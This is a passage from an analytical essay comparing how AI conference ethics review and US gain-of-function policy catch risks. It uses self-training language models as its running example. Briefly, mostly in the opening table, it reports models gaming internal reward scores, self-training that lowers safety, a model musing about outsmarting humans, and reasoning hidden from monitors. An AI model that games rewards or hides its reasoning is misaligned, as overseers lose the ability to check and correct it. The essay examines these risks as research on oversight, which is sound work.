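This research moved quickly, probably because a team that finds and fixes a fault in a popular method can publish a paper with a higher benchmark score. Such a team also benefits if the fault looks serious, so its description of the fault calls for some caution. Teams also have more reason to look for faults in accuracy, which benchmarks measure, than for faults that make a model harder to monitor or correct. The criticism of majority voting, for example, is mostly about wrong answers.

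The warning in *Absolute Zero* is the closest to the later evidence on safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports a decline in safety, which supports the view in *Absolute Zero* that self-training still needs oversight, but doesn't show that the model's sentence about outsmarting humans revealed one of its aims.

### Foresight and hindsight

For each of the main risks, only some of the information was available when the authors wrote, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing everything that others found later.

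| Risk | What the authors could have known | What required later work |
|---|---|---|
| Training strengthens a shared error | It follows from the rule for giving rewards | How often correct answers are in the minority on complex problems |
| A model cheats an internal score | The Intuitor team saw it happen | Whether a changing judge prevents it in much larger models, which is still unclear |
| Self-training makes a model less safe | The *Absolute Zero* team saw worrying reasoning in one model | The decline in safety across several models |
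| An agent pursues a flawed objective | Li and colleagues had already replaced one | How such agents behave where no live test can expose the flaw |
| Models reason without writing | Less written reasoning leaves less to check | How quickly leading models would learn to do it |

In most cases, the team already had the result in the middle column or could have derived it from its own method with some arithmetic. None of the entries in that column required a forecast about society.

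The items in the right-hand column were harder to predict. Zuo and colleagues could have worked out that a vote can reinforce a shared error, but not how common such errors would be in other models and on other questions. The speed at which leading models learned to reason without writing out their steps surprised even the specialists trying to forecast it.

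## Does ethics review change the research it flags?

When authors leave out a risk, a reviewer may still raise it by flagging the paper for ethics review. The authors usually respond by adding some discussion to the paper. Changes to the research itself seem uncommon, though the best evidence covers only rejected or withdrawn papers.

### From flag to decision

Suppose the team whose model writes, answers and grades its own practice problems had submitted its paper to NeurIPS in 2026. A reviewer who objected that nobody outside checks the grades could have flagged the paper for ethics review, as could the area chair. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) scheduled most of their work for two weeks in July and asked each of them to take up to five papers.

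Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), ethics reviewers "validate or disprove" the concern behind the flag, judge whether the authors have done enough about it, and suggest further safeguards where appropriate. Their comments go to the authors, the ordinary reviewers and the area chair. The authors can reply but can't submit a revised paper at this stage.

Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. In 2021, NeurIPS's program chairs could reject one on ethical grounds in extreme cases. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* gave that decision to the area chairs. Under the 2026 rules, area chairs consider the ethics comments when they assess a paper, and program chairs can again reject it on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

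Ordinary reviewers can also act on an ethical concern through their scores. NeurIPS reserves its two highest scores for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations" and lists such considerations as a possible reason for the lowest score. The worried reviewer could therefore help get the self-grading paper rejected even if no ethics reviewer agreed. Readers would probably never know, because NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged submissions and lets authors of accepted papers decide whether to publish their ethics reviews.

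Other conferences filter flags before ethics review, as ICLR's program chairs did in 2023. Under ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, written for the main conferences on language technology, ethics chairs discard mistaken flags before they assign reviewers. About 4% of submissions to those conferences have received a full ethics review. On ICML's 2026 form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a reviewer flags a paper by ticking a box and can then choose the expertise needed and explain the concern.

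### Few rejections

| Conference | Papers | Conditional acceptances | Rejections after ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 sent to ethics reviewers | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 flagged | 8 | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | About 150 flagged | 7 | 1 of the 7 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 flagged | 5 | None reported |

The 2020 figures look severe because NeurIPS sent its ethics reviewers only papers with strong technical reviews. The pool of ethics reviewers had 22 people, according to Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). Prunkl and colleagues report that NeurIPS accepted seven papers on the condition that their authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets.

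In 2021 NeurIPS extended ethics review to every flagged paper, whatever its chances of acceptance. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as "educational, not prohibitive". All eight conditionally accepted papers met their conditions. The organisers rejected one other paper because they thought its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due.

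*Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports similar results at the language conference NAACL. In 2023, ICLR's ethics committee discussed at least 20 of the 190 flagged papers in detail. ICLR accepted five flagged papers conditionally. It rejected the rest on technical merit or accepted them once their authors had clarified matters.

The low number of rejections partly reflects mistaken flags. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 419 flagged papers in the main track. Reviewers had chosen no category of concern for 115 of them, so the organisers read those and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. In 2021, some reviewers had flagged papers just because they disliked them, for instance for presenting results poorly.

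In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers and 25.6% of submissions overall. The gap is hard to interpret because a paper's weaknesses may have led to both the flag and the rejection.

### Requests for more discussion

The most detailed study of what ethics reviewers ask for is *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues. They read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. About 70% of the reviews raised substantive issues such as bias, privacy, surveillance or the use of discredited datasets. Another 22% raised policy issues, such as missing details about the approval of research on people or animals.

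Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material to the paper, and only 6% recommended removing any. Reviewers suggested identifying or discussing a problem about twice as often as reducing it (51% versus 27%). One reviewer told the authors they did not have to "fix" two concerns but should be able to say how those concerns affected the value of their model.

Liu and colleagues found that authors who replied to an ethics review were always open to at least some of its suggestions, but the analysis did not cover whether the final papers kept the promises made in those replies. The sample also consists mostly of accepted papers, because NeurIPS did not publish the reviews of 215 rejected ones. Authors replied to 58% of the reviews in the sample, compared with 31% of all ethics reviews that year, and those heading for rejection had less to gain from replying.

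The same study examined 231 of the optional impact statements from 2021. Authors often described the harm as outside their control. They attributed it to malicious users in 14% of the statements and warned about using the method in the wrong setting in 18%. Some passed responsibility to practitioners, usually by advising "caution" or "care" with little other guidance, and others left the problem to future research. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 11% of the statements and had put one into practice in 2%.

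A subtler way to disclaim responsibility was to attribute the problem to the whole subfield. One team wrote that clustering methods raise issues of fairness and privacy, and that its own method added no new ones. Ethics reviewers sometimes agreed with this kind of argument. When a team used two contested image datasets, a reviewer argued that the question of their use should not fall on a single team. That is fair to the team, but if every reviewer reasons this way, no paper has to address a shared problem.

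### What happens after rejection

A conference can insist on changes only while the authors want it to publish their paper. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what happens afterwards by following flagged ICLR papers to their next public version. They chose ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

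Researchers collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors before they resubmit it, so the researchers searched a database of scholarly works for likely matches. They compared 601 pairs by hand and confirmed 446 resubmissions. For each, they located the reviewer's concern and checked what had changed in the relevant part of the paper.

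| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

"Procedures" covers matters such as consent, data access and release, and "methods" covers data, models, evaluations and experimental design. The last three rows add up to 76 papers (17%). Their authors had, for example, added safety evaluations, removed identifying information, or obtained approval from a review board. For the self-grading team, adding a paragraph about the drift in its grades would count as a change of wording, while having people rate a sample of answers after every round would count as a change of method.

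Nishi and colleagues regard the 17% as worryingly low for a process meant to steer research. The result is better by the conferences' own standard, because ethics reviewers mostly ask for discussion, and another 153 teams changed what they said. Including those teams, 229 resubmissions (51%) responded to the concern in some way. For a training method, better wording can be useful even without changes to the research if other developers can learn from it how the method fails, but it is less useful if it only adds a sentence advising developers to take care.

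### Why concessions disappear

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded some points, but did not include these concessions in the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, while the others discussed technical matters. Several authors treated the concern as a dispute about the conventions of their discipline rather than a reason to change the research.

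Nishi and colleagues attribute this to the reviewers' loss of influence. While a paper is under review, its authors have a reason to agree with a critic who can still raise the score. After a rejection, that critic has no say in what happens to the work. Reviewers at the next conference may not notice the same problem, and nobody tells them about the earlier flag. NeurIPS instructs its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmission, because those could reveal who wrote the paper.

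An experiment at NeurIPS 2021 supports the second half of this explanation. Two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common. A paper that the first committee flagged therefore had about a 13% chance of a flag from the second. Acceptance decisions are noisy too, but less so. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), about half of the accepted papers would be accepted again if the conference repeated its review. The numbers of flags are small, and the second committee may have been right not to flag some of the papers that the first did.

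Nishi and colleagues approached 25 authors for interviews, and three agreed. One said that resubmissions were "mostly similar" apart from additions such as another table or more metrics, and that peer review serves "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

The remaining interviewee's team made much larger changes. They cut the disputed material, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. The interviewee accepted several concerns as fair but said the main criticism was about presentation. So authors may change much of their work without thinking that a reviewer has changed its direction, but three interviews can't show how common this is.

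### What the 17% leaves out

The study could miss the strongest effect a flag might have, making a team give up a harmful project. The researchers found no later version of 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. If teams had dropped 100 of these projects because of the flag, the share of changed research would rise from 17% to 32%. Most of the missing papers probably have more ordinary explanations, such as a student who moved on or a new title that the search didn't match.

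The 17% understates how often warranted flags were followed by changes, because some flags were mistaken. If a quarter of these flags were groundless, as in the main track of NeurIPS 2022, about 110 of the resubmissions would have needed no change, and the 76 changed papers would be about 23% of the rest.

The 17% figure could also overstate the influence of flags. A team may add a safety test because its project has developed, because a technical reviewer wanted one, or because the next conference requires it. Comparing two versions of a paper cannot separate these reasons from the influence of a flag. Comparing flagged papers with similar unflagged ones would help, since some teams whose papers were not flagged must also have added safety tests between conferences.

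Many of the flagged papers may also have had no ethics review. For ethics review, ICLR gave priority in 2023 to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and included lower-scoring ones only if it was considering them for acceptance. A study of rejected papers therefore mostly measures the effect of a flag, which may be smaller than the effect of an expert's detailed comments. It also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, where ICLR had the most power to insist on changes.

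All the data come from one conference, and 1,100 of the 2,498 flags come from the unusual 2026 round, when somebody exploited a security flaw to release the identities of authors and reviewers. ICLR (2026) then froze the discussion, restored the scores that reviewers had given before the authors replied, and assigned new area chairs. Authors that year could not raise their scores in the normal way by making concessions, so their papers are a poor test of the proposed explanation.

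Even with generous allowances for these problems, most of the traced papers reached their next version with the disputed methods and procedures intact.

### Disclosing old flags and reviewing earlier

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would give the category of the concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to review the concern, without showing the ordinary reviewers or area chairs the previous review, its scores or where it came from.

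Passing ethics flags on to the next conference would directly address the loss of influence, and that conference would remain free to disagree. But groundless flags could stay with papers, and reviewers might hesitate to flag a paper if they knew the flag would last. It would be sensible to pass on only concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed, although ICLR would then have to conduct ethics reviews of more of the papers it rejects.

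They also propose an early ethics submission, which authors would have to complete before submitting the full paper. A reviewer could then question the data collection or experimental design while the team could still change them. For the self-grading method, an early reviewer could see that the plan included no outside check and ask for one. But the drift in the grades appears only during training, so a later review would still be necessary. The extra stage would also add a lot of work at a conference like ICLR, which received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026.

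Third, they suggest matching reviewers more closely to a paper's field, because authors dismiss critics who seem to misunderstand the work. For capability methods, that would mean ethics reviewers who understand how training signals work. NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, and 92 of them had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness. NeurIPS did not list model supervision as an area of expertise.

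### Flags about oversight

No published account of ethics review describes a flag raised about a method that weakens people's oversight of a model. Bengio and colleagues' list of common issues in 2021 includes fake content, surveillance, withdrawn datasets and the treatment of paid annotators. NeurIPS (2023) counts flags by area of concern for the next two years, such as 122 main-track papers flagged for bias or fairness in 2023, but has no category for oversight. In their sample of review histories, Nishi and colleagues group privacy, security and safety together, and the six cases in that group could include a flag about oversight.

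NeurIPS came closest to giving a relevant instruction in its 2023 reviewer guidelines. It asked reviewers to consider whether authors had thought about deception and unintended consequences, and mentioned the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A reviewer could have raised the self-grading method in response to that instruction. A year later, the guidance for ethics reviewers gave autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes as its examples of safety and security issues.

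In 2021 and 2022, NeurIPS searched for papers that reviewers had failed to flag, using terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition". These terms came from earlier controversies, so the searches would probably have missed a paper that posed a new kind of risk.

One of the 2021 impact statements discussed the mismatch between an AI system's behaviour and human values. As a possible remedy, it suggested using data on human preferences to adjust and filter trained agents before deployment. Yuan and colleagues later replaced most human preference data with the model's own scores.

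A fuller answer is possible because ICLR's reviews are public and Nishi and colleagues have released the code they used to collect them. Researchers could read the reviews of all 2,498 flagged submissions for concerns about oversight. Counting how many ICLR papers on self-training received no flag would be just as informative.

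## How is gain-of-function research reviewed, and does that review catch more?

Conference reviewers see a project after it is finished, and authors can send a rejected paper to another conference. The United States reviews its riskiest pathogen research before the work begins, and the reviewers advise the agency that would fund it. They therefore have far more power over the research than conference reviewers do, but only over projects that someone refers to them.

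Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is uncontroversial, but a small share is disputed because it could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease in people. Virologists do such experiments to learn which natural mutations to watch for. But an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory, or somebody could use the published results to make a weapon.

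### From mousepox to the 2014 funding pause

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice produced a strain of mousepox that could defeat vaccines. This raised fears that somebody could alter smallpox similarly, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The researchers had not expected the result, so a review of their aims would probably have found nothing wrong.

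In 2004, a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The Fink report, as it is usually called, named seven kinds of experiment that scientists should discuss with experts before going ahead, including experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen escape detection. The committee mostly trusted scientists to regulate themselves, with help from existing university biosafety committees. It also proposed a national advisory board, and that year the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

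NSABB faced its hardest case in late 2011. Two research groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had funded both groups. That December, the board asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after the researchers had revised their papers, it supported publishing both, one of them by a vote of 12 to 6.

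By the time NSABB reviewed the papers, the altered viruses existed and one group had already described its results at a conference. Like the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, NSABB could do little except ask for changes to the text.

The government then moved review to an earlier stage. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to check the research they funded, and a September 2014 policy made universities responsible for part of this work. Reviewers looked for seven effects, such as making an agent easier to spread, in research on 15 listed agents and toxins. A project that involved both a listed agent and a listed effect could count as "dual-use research of concern", in which case its researchers needed a plan to reduce the risk.

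A month after the second policy, the White House paused new funding for research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The pause initially affected 18 federally funded projects, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

### Three sets of rules since 2017

The pause lasted until December 2017. White House guidance from that January had described the kind of review an agency would need before it could support such research again (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, then adopted a framework that followed this guidance. The framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are pathogens that could spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease, and that somebody has made more transmissible or more virulent. It excluded pathogens found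 in nature, however dangerous (ASPR, *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*). ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, coordinated the reviews.

Under the framework, reviewers at HHS asked whether a project was scientifically sound, whether its likely benefits justified its risks, and whether the researchers could answer the same question more safely. They also had to find the research ethically justifiable, and HHS listed scientific freedom among the values they should consider.

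In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that would have combined this review with the older dual-use review. Universities and funding agencies would have handled the less dangerous category of research, and federal departments would have handled the more dangerous one. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. NIH began suspending projects in June, following its *Implementation Update* (2025).

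The replacement took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bars federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, which led only to a review and only for research on listed agents. The funding ban can apply to research on any agent. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the consequences of the research. The 2026 policy also bars funding for life-sciences research in countries the government considers a concern.

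As of December 2026, the ban is in force, but the review that should accompany it does not seem to have started. The policy gave agencies 90 days (until 18 October) to set up a single independent review body and 120 days (until 17 November) to publish guidance, though an earlier passage allows 180 days for the guidance. According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a federally funded research centre will run the new body, with details to follow. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every suspended project on hold until NIH has set its own requirements. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory news for researchers, still listed no such requirements and advised institutions to keep watching for them.

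### One proposal under the 2026 policy

Suppose a university team asks NIH to fund a study of an animal virus that occasionally infects people. The researchers want to know which natural changes would make it more dangerous, and one experiment might produce a version that spreads more easily. The July policy sets out what should happen to their proposal once the new review body is working.

The process starts with the lead researcher, who must compare the project with two definitions before applying and sign a statement of the result. Research is "dangerous" if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. It is "potentially" dangerous if it could produce such an outcome. Of the two, only potentially dangerous research can receive federal money, and only after review. The team is not trying to make a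 more transmissible virus and thinks one is unlikely to result, so it chooses the second definition.

The university then checks that choice. A committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest works with the lead researcher on a first analysis of risks and benefits. A designated official certifies that the application is accurate, under penalty of law.

If NIH wants to fund the project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, and passes both to the independent body. That body is to include experts in microbiology, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and other fields. It has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in urgent cases, and NIH makes the decision.

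The plan can restrict access to the laboratory, strengthen cybersecurity and require the team to warn journals before submitting a paper. It can also change the experiments, and here it probably would, because the policy requires a plan to ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. Doing the risky experiment more safely would not be enough. The team would have to redesign the experiment or persuade the reviewers that a more transmissible virus was very unlikely.

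Once the work begins, the university committee checks it at least once a year. If the virus becomes more transmissible anyway, the lead researcher must stop immediately and tell NIH within 24 hours. If a researcher fails to recognise or report such a result, both the researcher and the university can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Under the policy, compliance is also a condition of payment under the law on false claims, so a false statement could lead to a lawsuit.

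If NIH refuses, the policy provides no appeal. The team can remove the experiment and apply again, or look for private money. A university that takes federal life-sciences funding must report privately funded work of this kind to its main federal funder every year, and the policy "strongly" encourages it to have procedures for stopping the most dangerous work. A company that takes no federal money does not have to report anything, although failing to report could count against it if it later applies for federal funding.

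The same proposal could have had a different outcome under the 2017 framework. NIH would have referred it to HHS only if the agency reasonably anticipated that the work would involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, and a virus that seldom infects people might not have qualified. If NIH had referred it, the reviewers could have approved the risky experiment because of its benefits. Reviewers under the 2026 policy mainly have to decide which definition the project meets, although they also have to weigh any contribution to new medicines or vaccines.

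### Four projects reviewed

The new policy has no record yet, so the evidence comes from its predecessors and from the suspensions of 2025.

| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects initially affected by the 2014 pause | 18 |
| Proposals and projects on listed agents that NIH supported, December 2017 to June 2024 | About 200 to 300 a year |
| Projects that NIH referred to the HHS reviewers from 2018 | 4 |
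| Referred projects that the researchers changed to make them fundable | 3 |
| Referred projects that received no funding | 1 |
| Projects suspended in 2025 | 40 |

Some of the changes were substantial. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* describes a project, referred in 2019, for which NIH funded everything except the work on enhanced pathogens. The one project that received no funding, referred in 2024, had consisted mainly of such work. GAO reports that for two of the four projects, the reviewers recommended changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, but concluded that no safer method could answer the same question.

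All four projects that reached the HHS reviewers were altered or went unfunded, whereas Nishi and colleagues found changes to methods or procedures in 17% of the flagged machine learning papers they traced. Four is a very small sample, and NIH had already picked out these projects as unusually risky. Still, a large difference is unsurprising, because the pathogen researchers needed the money before they could begin.

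The number of referrals is harder to interpret. NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the listed agents, or between 1,300 and 2,000 over those six and a half years, counting some long projects more than once. Four referrals is a small fraction of that total, but most of these projects would never have qualified for the HHS review, because the 15 listed agents include some dangerous ones, such as anthrax, that don't spread from person to person.

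The count also leaves out changes that researchers made earlier. When staff at NIH's infectious disease institute find that a proposal needs the HHS review, they can let the applicants choose whether to go through with it, remove the experiments that require it, or submit a new proposal. A team that removed a dangerous experiment would not appear among the four, and HHS does not publish how many teams did so.

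This lack of figures was GAO's main criticism in 2026. HHS agencies already collected information on the outcomes of their reviews and shared it with other parts of the government. But officials at the Food and Drug Administration, an HHS agency, told GAO they did not publish it because nobody required them to. GAO recommended that HHS publish the outcomes, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. ICLR is more open than the US government in this respect because it makes its reviews public.

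It is also unclear how much harm reviewers could have prevented. None of the sources GAO examined identified an accident or outbreak that definitely resulted from this research. One of the eight experts it interviewed believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible. Most scientists would agree that a single escape could be catastrophic, but we can't calculate from these data how many the reviews have prevented.

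### Work that review missed

Critics of the 2017 framework complained that dangerous projects could avoid it. NIH had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS never gave its agencies a standard for interpreting that phrase. In 2023, GAO warned that this and other gaps might allow such research to proceed without appropriate oversight. It recommended standard terms, but HHS had not adopted any by December 2025.

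NSABB reached a similar conclusion in early 2023, after the government asked it to evaluate both review systems. It considered the definitions too narrow, because a researcher could start with a fairly mild pathogen and end up with a dangerous one. The board wanted HHS to review any experiment likely to have that result. It also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine development.

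The best-known example is an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity, that paid for experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH staff had decided beforehand that the project fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. As a precaution, they told EcoHealth to report any marked increase in the growth of a modified virus. In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one modified virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the charge. NIH also said the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.

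Whoever was right about the reporting, the HHS reviewers never saw the project, and the precaution worked only if the people doing the experiment reported a problem. A conference checklist also relies on researchers to report the risks of their own work.

The 2026 policy keeps self-reporting but adds checks. The university and the funding agency both examine the lead researcher's statement, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of negative statements each year, chosen at random. A researcher who wrongly denies that a project is risky would face at most a one-in-four chance of an audit in a given year, and the auditors would still have to spot the mistake. That is probably enough to discourage deliberate lies, but it will do less to prevent honest errors, because researchers who don't see the danger have no reason to fear an audit.

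### Work that review delayed

The opposite complaint is that vague definitions delay useful research. The definition NIH applied in 2025, reproduced in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), excluded very few pathogens. It covered research that made any infectious agent or toxin "with the potential to cause disease" more harmful or more transmissible.

About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the controversy. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is a poor fit for a policy that grew out of fears of a fast-moving pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. Some of the suspended research had been on hold for about 17 months by late November 2026.

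The July policy has not settled the matter, although the government promises a "single, clear standard" in its official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter regulation, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording will complicate matters.

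The hypothetical team's funding depends on whether its experiment has a "substantial risk" of producing a more transmissible virus or merely could produce one. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but it does not define a substantial risk, so two careful scientists could classify the same experiment differently.

ASM, the main US society of microbiologists, also objects to the breadth of the categories. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research into detecting and treating disease. Infectious disease experts quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026)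 gave a similar warning about future outbreaks.

How much harm the delays did depends on what the research would have achieved, and scientists disagree about that too. Seven of GAO's eight experts said this kind of work had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments.

The two complaints are compatible because the 2017 definition was narrow enough to miss projects, while the 2025 definition was broad enough to cover tuberculosis research. When the government replaced its list of pathogens with a judgement about consequences, it missed fewer risky projects but flagged more that didn't need review.

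### Pathogen review and conference review compared

| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy | Conference ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The funding agency expects an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The researcher's signed statement, or a check by the university or agency | A reviewer's flag |
| Timing | Before funding | Before funding, then at least yearly | After the work is finished |
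| Who decides | The funding agency, advised by HHS reviewers | The funding agency, advised by an independent body | Area or program chairs, advised by ethics reviewers |
| Sanction | No funding, or funding with conditions | The same, plus up to five years without federal life-sciences money | Conditions on publication, or rejection |
| Private work | Mostly not covered | Universities and companies with federal life-sciences money must report it | Covered if the authors submit it |
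| Evidence of effect | All four referred projects changed or unfunded | None yet | Methods or procedures changed in 17% of traced ICLR resubmissions |

Pathogen review is stronger in most of these rows, but not in its coverage of privately funded work. Meta paid for much of the research on self-rewarding models, but ICML reviewed the paper because the team wanted to publish it there. A company that did equivalent work on a virus with its own money could have avoided the 2017 review.

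The table also suggests that pathogen review works more because of timing and money than because of better foresight. In all four cases, somebody at NIH had recognised the danger before the HHS reviewers saw the proposal, and the reviewers' contribution was to act on it. Compared with impact statements, the review leads to changes in more of the research it flags, but no evidence shows that it catches a larger share of the risks it should.

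The yearly checks and the 24-hour rule have no equivalent at a conference. Both matter because some dangers appear only in the results, as with mousepox and the drift in the self-grading example.

### Pathogens and training methods

Controls on pathogens work partly because pathogens are physical things. The Federal Select Agent Program legally requires laboratories to register before possessing certain dangerous agents, whoever funds the research, and inspectors can visit a building and count the vials. A training method such as Zuo and colleagues' majority vote has no physical location to inspect, and anyone with the paper, an open model and enough computing power can use it.

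Refusing to fund one team therefore achieves less in machine learning. Few other laboratories have the skill, samples and secure facilities to do a virus experiment that NIH turns down, but if a funder turns down a self-training experiment, a company can run it the following month. The difference is smaller once results are public, since a paper on a dangerous virus can also help others repeat the work, which is why NSABB asked the journals to withhold details in 2011.

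The lack of a list matters less than it might seem, because US officials have given up their own list of agents and now judge research by its effects. One of the seven outcomes they consider is making an agent better able to evade detection. A model whose reasoning people can no longer read poses a loosely similar problem. But AI researchers still disagree about how to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, whereas virologists have standard ways to compare how easily two viruses spread. Even with their better measurements, biologists can't agree on how much risk is substantial.

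The timing of the harm also differs. An altered virus can escape on the day a laboratory makes it, so a review after the experiment comes too late. A faulty training method does little harm until a developer uses it on a far more capable system. Approving small training experiments in advance is therefore less important, and a review at publication has some value that it would not have for a virus.

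The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if researchers use it to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in computational research. The government has therefore chosen to monitor the part of biology that most resembles machine learning rather than review each project.

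### A question from a weapons laboratory

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an episode that shows what can go unnoticed in computational work. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used machine learning to propose new medicines, and its software steered away from molecules it predicted would be toxic. Then Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to a conference on new technologies and asked how someone might misuse such software.

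The company's researchers wrote that the thought "had never previously struck" them. To prepare their talk, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of these, and a prediction of toxicity may be wrong. Anyone who wanted to use one would also have to manufacture it, which is difficult and in many cases restricted by law.

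No review would have required the company to consider this beforehand, because it was a private business that did its work on computers and had no dangerous substances. The researchers were not careless, but even their work on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them think about misuse.

The question from Spiez was much more specific than anything on a conference form. Authors answering a checklist item about "negative societal impacts" have to think of the harm themselves. Because chemical weapons were their profession, the Swiss specialists were able to name the harm and ask how the company's own software could contribute to it. The question was also easy to test with this method, since the researchers only had to change what the software was looking for and run it overnight.

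## Which reviews of academic research could catch risks to oversight?

The drug company's researchers recognised the danger of their software once a weapons specialist asked them a specific question. A review of training methods could similarly help researchers recognise risks to oversight if it met four conditions. It would have to take place while the team could still change the research, include a question about oversight, involve somebody who understands training signals, and give the team a reason to act on the answer.

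Training by majority vote, in which a model learns from its own most common answer, is a good test case because a reviewer could infer its main fault from the reward rule before the first experiment.

### Funding that depends on a review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 as a condition of grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

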